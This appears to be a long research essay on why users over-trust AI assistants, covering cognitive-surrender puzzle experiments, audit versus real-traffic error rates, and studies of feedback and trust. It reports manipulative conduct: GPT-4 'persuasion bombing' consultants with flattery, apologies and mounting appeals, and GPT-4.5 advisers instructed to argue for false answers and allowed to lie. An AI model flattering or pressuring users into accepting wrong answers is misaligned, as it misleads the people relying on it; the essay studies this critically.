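A user can ask an assistant a question they could have worked out alone, get a wrong answer, and never notice the error. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call one version of this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still thinking about.

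Their experiments used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking such an answer takes only a few seconds of arithmetic.

In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 participants an optional chat window running GPT-4o and gave another 121 no AI. Hidden instructions made the assistant return either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants who had the chat window opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%.

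| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving right answers | 71.0% |
| AI available and giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the assistant's influence. It covers only the questions on which people chose to ask for help, and many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The solution rates in the table are better evidence because the study randomly assigned who had the assistant and when it was wrong. Access to wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 points. If an unopened chat window made no difference, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of questions on which people opened it, so wrong advice lowered the share solved on those questions by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same reasoning, right advice raised the share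 solved by about 46 points on the questions where people opened the chat.

The participants caught some of the errors, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. Half of the answers were wrong, but using those rates as d and f in the formula gives a felt error rate of about 14%. This is only a rough estimate, because rejecting an answer measures reliance rather than belief. Other versions of the experiment had similar results. In the second experiment, participants with no time limit followed 75% of the wrong answers they asked for and 80% of the right ones. In the third, participants who were not paid for accuracy followed 80% of the wrong answers they asked for and 88% of the right ones.

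Participants' confidence in their own answers is more direct evidence that they didn't notice the assistant's errors. Those with the assistant were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it, a difference of nearly 12 points. But the assistant raised the average share of puzzles solved by only 5 or 6 points, because it was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

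People may look something up when they feel unsure, so when they feel less doubt, they check fewer answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, named in its title, which persists "even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized".

"Surrender" may still be too strong a word for what Shaw and Nave observed. They recorded whether people adopted an answer, not how much thought they gave it. Some participants may have read the explanation, considered it and been wrongly convinced. It was also reasonable to expect a well-known assistant to solve a short puzzle. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy, and nobody told the participants that this assistant had been instructed to give wrong answers.

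Under the cost-of-checking rule, participants in the first experiment had little reason to check, because wrong answers carried no penalty. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been correct, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%. Participants in the first experiment evidently could have caught more errors, though even with pay and feedback people missed more than half.

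### Asking the assistant to check itself

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the assistant whether it is sure. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources but more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot.

Asking an assistant to confirm its answer is useful only if it confirms right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of its answers are right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that when asked, it confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a confirmation, the odds that the answer is right are 9 × 95 ÷ 80, or about 10.7 to 1, so the probability has risen only from 90% to 91%. Confirmation from an independent source that supported 95% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones would raise it to 98%. These rates are invented, but they show how a user can check every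 answer and learn almost nothing. Similarly, if an assistant withdraws right answers as readily as wrong ones whenever it is challenged, a withdrawal is no evidence of an error.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes research by Kate Kellogg of MIT, Steven Randazzo of Harvard and several colleagues, who analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants were using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically kept it and added more statistics in support. When they asked further questions, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its transparency, but still gave the same recommendation. If they persisted, its replies drew on a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

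GPT-4's apologies may be the most misleading part of its replies for a user trying to judge accuracy. It would admit an error but present it as minor, or tell a consultant that their assessment was correct and then argue for its original conclusion. A user who reads such a reply has some reason to feel that their check worked.

The study has weaknesses as evidence about wrong answers. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, objects that it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily defending a mistake when it kept to its recommendation. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds under the pressure, so there is better evidence that the model tried to persuade them than that it succeeded. Accounts also differ on the number of participants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical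 Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, perhaps because the figure of 72 counts only those who tried to validate the model's output.

Asking a chatbot again can sometimes help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. Their chatbot could search the web, so a follow-up question may have brought in new evidence. GPT-4 could not have done this in the consultants' task if it was only reworking the same case material. Participants who consulted other AI tools were also more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. This suggests that people who ask a second chatbot do better for other reasons. Yazan and colleagues still recommend consulting other AI tools, which is probably better than asking the same chatbot twice, as long as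 the two systems don't draw on the same misleading pages.

### Who is still a user

People who have bad experiences with an assistant may stop using it, and reports from its users then leave out those experiences. In the earlier example, each person checked ten random answers from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time. If everyone who found two or more errors stops using it, about 74% of the people remain. On average, 5% of the answers they checked were wrong, compared with 23% for those who left. Even if everyone reports their experience accurately, the remaining users' reports will put the error rate at about half its true value.

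This could explain some of the gap in trust in news from chatbots between users (44%) and non-users (17%), but probably not most of it. Many non-users never tried a chatbot, often because they were not interested. A one-time survey also cannot distinguish people who quit after an error from people who never started.

The distortion should fade for users who keep checking, since their next ten answers will contain one error on average, like anyone else's. It lasts for users who found no errors early on, decided checking was a waste of time, and stopped. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return after one conversation with an assistant that agreed with them, so such an assistant may keep more users if people act on that willingness.

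## Fourth explanation: audits ask harder questions than users do

Someone who mostly asks for recipes, football results and shorter emails may see few errors, while an auditor who asks about war propaganda sees many. If this difference in questions, A − U, accounts for most of the gap, users' trust needs little correction, and people who read an audit as a forecast of everyday use are mistaken.

Popular Science's *Study* makes that mistake when it combines Oumi's audit of AI Overviews with Google's volume of over five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. Oumi found 9% of answers wrong on benchmark questions, and the rate for ordinary searches could be quite different. Many searches also produce no overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. Suppose 13.7% of them produced an overview, the share that *Measuring Google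 AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found for trending US searches. An error rate of 9% would then mean about 7 million wrong overviews an hour, and a rate of 2% would mean under 2 million.

### Selecting for difficulty

If every model scores 99% on a test, the test can't be used to compare them, so test makers have good reason to remove easy questions. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an extreme case, a test of 2,500 questions on subjects such as ancient Palmyrene inscriptions. While building the test, its makers removed any question that an AI system answered correctly. The first models to take the exam were therefore almost bound to score badly, and they did. Artificial Analysis made a milder cut to its test of factual recall, dropping the questions that had become too easy.

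Even a light filter can raise an error rate far above its everyday level. Take a chatbot that receives 1,000 questions (the numbers are invented). On 900 easy ones it has a 2% chance of error, and on 100 hard ones a 50% chance, so it gets about 68 wrong, or 6.8%. Someone builds a test from those 68 questions, 18 easy and 50 hard, and puts them to the same chatbot again. It now gets about 25 wrong, an error rate of 37%. If q is the chance that a question produces an error, and each attempt is independent, the expected error rate on the filtered test is

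E[q²] ÷ E[q] = E[q] + Var(q) ÷ E[q]

Here E is the average over the original questions and Var is the variance, which measures how much q differs between them. The filter has no effect if all questions are equally hard, and a large effect if errors are concentrated in a few kinds of question.

Auditors can also make questions harder by how they word them. Half of the questions in the NPR and NewsGuard test assumed that a false story was true, and in the Stanford-led news audit, including a falsehood in the question cut some chatbots' accuracy by more than half. Suppose a chatbot fails 8% of ordinary questions and 60% of those with a false premise. An audit with equal numbers of each would measure a 34% error rate, while a user who includes a false premise once in 50 questions would get a wrong answer 9% of the time.

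Some tests also take away web search, which most assistants now have. The Artificial Analysis benchmark measures what a model can recall, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often a chatbot that looks things up will be wrong. But search does not always help, since chatbots may draw on unreliable pages, as NewsGuard points out.

### The companies' reply

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the queries it tested were "rare" and not representative of normal use. DuckDuckGo, whose search summaries NPR also tested, made a similar criticism. Both companies are probably right about the individual questions, since few people will ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery.

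However, Google's description of AI Overviews weakens this defence. Xu and colleagues quote the company as saying that overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and one appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 questions. Google could have shown only links for such unusual queries, as it does for many political searches.

The rarity of hard questions also doesn't show how often the assistants fail on common ones. Google has the search logs needed to find out. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader points out that Google disputed Oumi's audit without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. He argues that companies operating at Google's scale should pay for independent audits.

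Google updated some of the responses that failed, and Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR passed on. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but repeating the audit with those questions would show an improvement even if summaries for other questions had not improved.

### Error rates on real conversations

OpenAI has published some of the figures closest to ordinary use in its system cards, which describe how it tested its models. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, included a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on.

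| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The figure for GPT-4o fits poorly with the view that audits exaggerate. OpenAI found a major wrong claim in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses, and the broadcasters found a significant inaccuracy in 20% of answers across four assistants. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model when the broadcasters collected those answers in mid-2025. The definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but this comparison gives no sign that the broadcasters' questions were unusually hard, possibly because they started from what BBC audiences search for.

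Later figures are lower. OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, covering GPT-5.2, in December 2025. According to the news site AIgazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had a major error in tests on prompts designed to mirror real conversations. In January 2026, the chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims 28% of the time. Some of that difference comes from the models, since NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots rather than this one slower, more careful model, but the questions very likely explain much of it.

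The same report also shows why error rates from different system cards are hard to compare. It lists errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 7.3% of its responses. In August, the figures for that model were 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Since the first rate fell and the second rose, OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model version in between. The published figures therefore support several answers to how often GPT-5 Thinking was wrong in ordinary use.

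OpenAI's 2026 cards put more weight on hard cases. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI grader with web access looked for mistakes. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on all three sets, but OpenAI warns that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination results only for conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in normal use. Flagged conversations are again the only hallucination test in the October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

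Flagged conversations are useful for testing whether a new model repeats old mistakes. But users can flag only the errors they suspect. If they miss most errors, a model could improve greatly on this test and still make the mistakes nobody notices.

The August card also reports a case where results from a hard test and live use differed. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, but the company saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. These were breaches of safety policy, not factual errors, but the example shows that a worse score on hard cases need not mean a worse experience for most people. Alternatively, the live trial could have been too small to catch a rare failure.

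### AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis got closer to ordinary searches without access to Google's logs. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the queries trending in the US and searched Google for them using an automated browser with no search history. The 55,393 queries produced 7,583 AI overviews. An AI model split these into 98,020 claims and checked each against the full text of the pages the overview cited.

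Of all claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its own source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Another overview, for example, named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, which none of its sources mentioned. The researchers also could not read most social media posts and videos, which some overviews cite. If those sources supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflated the rate, because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages. Supported claims can also be false if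 the source is wrong, so neither 11% nor 5.3% can substitute for U.

Google responded to NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and that the system runs related searches in the background. The first point doesn't help Google's case much, because Xu and colleagues checked each claim against all the cited pages. The background searches could explain where some of the facts missing from those pages came from, but a reader who follows the links still won't find those facts.

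The unsupported claims were also concentrated in some of the overviews. 42% of overviews had none, whereas only about 22% would have had none if the faults fell at random, given 13 claims per overview and an 11% chance of a fault in each (0.89¹³). About 3% of overviews had support for fewer than half their claims.

That 42% can be compared with a figure from Oumi, whose benchmark questions were supposedly much less typical. Oumi found that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Including wrong answers that matched their sources could raise the fully supported share to 48% at most. The two teams used different checkers, so the comparison is loose, but citations don't seem to have been much better for popular searches than for benchmark questions. The question mix may therefore explain little of this kind of fault.

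Trending searches are also unrepresentative of all searches. Half of the queries were about sport and only 0.5% were about health. People have probably written more about a topic that millions are searching for than about one that a single person searches for. Overviews appeared for 65% of queries phrased as full questions and 9.5% of other queries. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and depend more on the answer.

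### When rare questions matter most

Suppose a person asks an AI 1,000 questions. It gets 2% of the 990 everyday questions wrong, and each mistake wastes five minutes. The other ten are serious questions, about a visa or a drug dose, for example. It gets 20% of those wrong, and each mistake wastes 20 hours. The overall error rate is only 2.2%, and a person who expects that rate is perfectly calibrated on average. But the everyday errors waste less than two hours in total, while the two serious errors waste 40. An audit of only the ten serious questions would estimate the overall error rate poorly, but it would be a much better guide to how much time this person stands to lose.

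Health is the obvious place to look for such errors, but the results for overviews are mixed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, health had the best-supported claims of any category, at 95%, though this rests on only 74 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of questions about baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. These findings are compatible, because an overview can repeat its sources faithfully and still omit a warning that a parent needed, and checking individual claims would not reveal the omission.

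A single false answer can also seriously harm someone who never asked a question, even if the system answers other searches accurately. A court in Munich found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Google had argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

Questions built on a false story are a tiny share of all traffic, but someone who has just heard the story and believed it would naturally ask one. Leading questions in an audit are therefore a realistic test for that person.

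Outsiders can't sample private conversations, so developers measure their own products' errors in ordinary use and decide which results to release. OpenAI did publish the unflattering 22% figure for o3, so developers don't always hide bad results, but outsiders can't check whether the sampled conversations were typical. An AI grader with web access may also accept a wrong answer if it finds the same misleading page that the assistant used.

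### Right once and right every time

Some tests overstate how accurate assistants are. The Stanford-led audit offered five possible answers, which made its questions much easier than open ones. Asking each question only once can also overstate accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with tasks that most people find simple. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

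The Google researchers arranged 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the versions in a family. They scored 100% when given several tries and credit for any success, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time.

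Part of the fall occurs because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Most people ask once, so the single-try figure is still the one to compare with the error rate they perceive. But consistency matters when they generalize from that one answer. Someone who sees an assistant read one receipt correctly may assume that it can read receipts, and hand over the next 20 without checking the results. At 97% accuracy, there is a 46% chance that at least one of those will be wrong.

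Kelly and colleagues' sample of easy questions was skewed toward ones that models fail, though. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, the same kind of filter that makes other benchmarks hard. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a person who only types questions will probably see fewer such failures.

### A study that would settle the shares

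To split the gap properly, researchers would need to measure A, U and F for the same assistant at the same time. They could recruit ordinary users who agree to share their conversations, pick answers at random, and immediately ask each user how likely the answer is to be right. Experts would then grade the same answers without seeing the ratings. The grades would give U, and the ratings would give F. To get A, the researchers would put a standard audit's questions to the same version of the assistant and have the experts grade the answers by the same rules. Comparing the users' ratings with the experts' grades would also show how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

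A moderately sized study could estimate the averages. If U is around 5%, about 1,800 graded answers would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. The study would need somewhat more if each user supplied several. But if only 1% of questions are high-stakes, a random sample of 1,800 would include about 18 of them. The researchers would have to sample high-stakes questions more heavily and then give them less weight when estimating U.

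People who know that researchers will read their questions may not ask about private matters such as a rash or a debt. Asking people to rate answers also makes them more suspicious than usual, so researchers should ask only a random half of the users for ratings and compare how often each half acts on the answers. Many requests, such as for a poem or advice about a friend, have no correct answer, and experts will disagree about some that do.

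Several studies have parts of this design.

| Study | Whose questions | Belief recorded | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 chart | ChatGPT users' own | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's flagged conversations | ChatGPT users' own | Only that the user reported an error | New models' answers, not those the users saw |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Hospital staff's own | No | Yes, by three doctors |
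| Shekar and colleagues | Patients' own | Yes, but by other people | Yes, by physicians |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam and trivia questions | Yes, by participants | Yes, against an answer key |

The health study by Shekar and colleagues comes closest to testing this explanation, because lay people and physicians judged the same answers to real patients' questions. But the lay people had not asked the questions themselves. A patient who knows their own symptoms might notice an error that a stranger would miss, or might accept a reassuring answer more readily because they want it to be true.

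OpenAI could get closer with data it already holds by having outside experts grade the original answers in random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. That would give the error rate on users' own questions and show how many errors go unreported. To fully measure belief, OpenAI would still have to ask some users what they thought of the answer, because people often notice a mistake without reporting it.

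## Whether feedback corrects trust

Researchers can test why users misjudge an assistant by giving some users ground-truth feedback, which tells them whether an answer was correct after they have relied on it. This feedback should correct their trust if they misjudge the assistant because they see a small and skewed sample of its errors. If they believe it because its answers are fluent and well argued, they may go on believing it even after learning that earlier answers were false. If both causes operate, feedback would reduce misplaced reliance without ending it.

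### An assistant with a known record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments of this kind in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a swimming pool's water level rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of the 90 students who tried out the questions got this right. They averaged 47% across all 30 questions.

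Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie. Participants had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, though two of those answers were wrong. Depending on the participant's group, the adviser argued for the right answer on all four, two or none of these questions. In every group, it agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on two.

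On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on that question.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | AI, in conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | AI, in conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
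| 3 (420 people) | AI, in conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI, in conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | AI, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | AI, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 people advised) | AI, in conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed the assistant less if it had a bad record. In the second, they got no feedback, and the record made no difference. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people, about as many as one that had been right four times.

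Those two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the participants could have explained the contrast. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The record again had a large effect on those who received feedback (67% against 21%) and no significant effect on those who did not (38% against 48%).

People did catch some errors without feedback. On the first four questions of the second experiment, an assistant that was always right persuaded people who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. Afterwards, people rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors. Yet this had no visible effect on what they did on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure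 enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

### Why 61% followed an assistant that had always been wrong

In the first experiment, the assistant's influence fell over the first four questions, and by the fourth it persuaded only 35% of the people it disagreed with. But after seeing proof of four errors, 61% of participants still accepted its fifth answer.

The rebound probably happened because the researchers had picked a fifth question that each participant was especially unsure about. Average confidence on it was 21%, compared with 91% on the first four. People this unsure might change their answer without any persuasion, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would do so by chance.

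Following the assistant may even have been reasonable for someone who already trusted chatbots. Suppose a participant starts with as much trust as if they had seen a chatbot get nine out of ten questions right. Four errors in a row bring that record to nine out of 14, or 64%. On the confidence scale, 0% meant a coin toss and 100% meant certainty, so a confidence of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. If the participant and the assistant disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the assistant is right is

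(0.64 × 0.40) ÷ (0.64 × 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.60) ≈ 54%

In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence, which corresponds to about a 97.5% chance of being right. The same calculation gives the assistant's answer only a 4% chance of being right. This fits the much lower share of participants, 21%, who followed the assistant that was always wrong.

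A participant with no earlier opinion of the assistant should have been much more wary. If every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, four errors out of four would leave a one-in-six chance that the next answer was right. The experiment did not measure what participants thought of chatbots beforehand, so it cannot show how much of the 61% came from earlier trust and how much from the assistant's arguments. The instructions called the assistant only "an advisor", but most participants probably guessed that it was an AI, as 94% of those who had talked to the AI did in the fourth experiment.

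Participants' stated trust had fallen further than their reliance. They rated the reliability of the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that was always right. They thought it about equally likely that the assistant that was always wrong was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

### Feedback can also raise trust too far

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". An older study of advisers in general, Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), similarly found that reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

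The third experiment, in which people had firm answers of their own, complicates that conclusion. Feedback cut the share of people persuaded by the assistant that had always been wrong from 48% to 21%, but it raised the share persuaded by the one that had always been right from 38% to 67%. In the first two experiments, feedback could do little to increase trust because people were unsure of the fifth answer and nearly everyone followed the assistant anyway.

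In the third experiment this did harm, because the assistant's fifth answer was always false. Two-thirds of the people who had seen it answer correctly four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the assistant contradicted it. Feedback had improved their estimate of the assistant's past accuracy but had not helped them recognise the false answer. It can therefore correct calibration without improving discrimination.

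Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct, with no argument. Hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback showing a bad record made both less persuasive, but after four confirmed errors, conversations still persuaded 21% of people and hints only 6%. A well-argued case therefore seems to remain somewhat persuasive even when people have seen the assistant's bad record. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because conversations also offer reasons. Each of these groups also had only about 50 people.

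The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and adults recruited online instead of students, and everyone received feedback. Some advisers were other participants, who, like the AI, had to argue for an assigned answer. Participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, including on questions where the two had agreed from the start. On the fifth question, the share of participants persuaded by the AI was 35 percentage points higher when it had a perfect record than when its record was mixed. For human advisers the difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

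These human advisers were not experts. Nearly half the time, they had to argue against their own chosen answer, and their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. People may give little credit to an adviser who turns out to be right but cannot explain why. The result therefore doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor with an equally good record.

### How far the results carry over

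An assistant instructed to defend a falsehood may mislead users more than one that makes an ordinary mistake, because an ordinary assistant can back down when a user objects. The AI advisers in these experiments were instructed not to back down, and they did so in only 4% of conversations. When they disagreed with a participant, they prevailed 71% of the time if they held firm and 8% of the time if they backed down. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they received both payment and feedback.

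GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5. The newer models are right more often, but nothing suggests that their wrong answers are less persuasive.

The assistants' records were also far more extreme than those of real products. A user can rarely use four answers to distinguish an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 20% of the time, since the first gets all four right 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and the second 41% (0.8⁴). The user would need feedback on about 70 answers to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards.

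*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested less extreme records. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong, followed by a summary of the results. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

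If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. Bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20, so people took the record into account, but not nearly enough. They also bid too little at every error rate, especially for the best tool. Some of this underbidding may have come from caution about gambling or doubt about their ability to write instructions for the tool. Still, people can keep underusing a tool after seeing its good record.

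More feedback can teach people which answers to doubt if the answers come with a useful signal. In an experiment from Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people saw an AI's guess about which colour of dots was most common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the guess was right, found out immediately, and did this 50 times. When the AI was overconfident, participants judged 55% of its guesses correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten.

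Participants had more trouble when the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Correct judgements rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of this group were still doing little better than chance near the end. Even the 87% comes from favourable conditions, because the AI made no arguments and its confidence scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of its guesses correctly. An assistant that sounds equally sure of everything gives users much less to learn from.

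### Judging an adviser without feedback

People can sometimes judge an adviser's accuracy from how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability a, and an adviser is independently right with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with an adviser who is right 60% of the time. Over many questions, that difference could reveal which adviser is better. But a person who is right only half the time will agree with every adviser on half of the questions, however good the adviser is.

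Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people refine this method by using their own confidence. Someone who contradicts you gives you good reason to doubt them if you were sure of your answer, but little if you were guessing. In their experiments, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard a recorded adviser's opinion. Even without feedback, participants could tell better advisers from worse ones as long as the advisers' errors were independent of their own, but shared errors distorted their trust.

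This helps explain why people learned so little without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. By design, the participants had answered half of the first four questions wrongly, and every assistant agreed with them on exactly half, so they couldn't use agreement to work out which assistant they had. The design is artificial, but people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know are in a similar position.

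People can also prefer an adviser who agrees with them to one who is more accurate. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 people in the final data, in which participants got to know two advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more, participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely, but participants generally leaned towards advisers who agreed with them.

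Searching for errors is not a reliable substitute for feedback either. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to look for problematic, questionable or unfair chatbot responses. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

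A higher rating makes sense for someone who searched well and found nothing, and it could make sense for someone who expected several problems and found one. But Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are poorly equipped to uncover such problems, so a user's failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start also flagged fewer problems. Many participants were looking for bias or unfairness, so the results may not apply fully to factual errors.

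Outside experiments, people's reactions to discovering that an assistant can be wrong vary widely. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that experience of false answers had not changed their trust in ChatGPT, 20% said it had fallen a little, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because someone who already expected occasional errors had no reason to revise their view. One respondent seems to have lost trust on seeing the survey's own example of a false answer, and wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". A single example shows that errors happen but not how often, so it is a poor basis for either keeping or losing trust.

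General warnings contain even less information about a particular answer. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found in an experiment with 508 people that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels on an overly agreeable chatbot changed what people thought of it without changing its effect on them.

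### Which tasks give feedback

Users get some of the quickest and clearest feedback when they ask AI for code or directions. A crash or a dead end exposes the mistake within minutes, and the user knows which answer caused it. But success is only partial evidence of a good answer. Code can run and still produce wrong totals or contain a security flaw, and a driver who arrives on time doesn't learn that another route was shorter.

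Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to arrive. By then the user may have forgotten what the assistant recommended, or be using a different model. The outcome also depends on other things. A candidate who follows a chatbot's advice and doesn't get the job cannot easily tell whether the advice was bad or another applicant was better.

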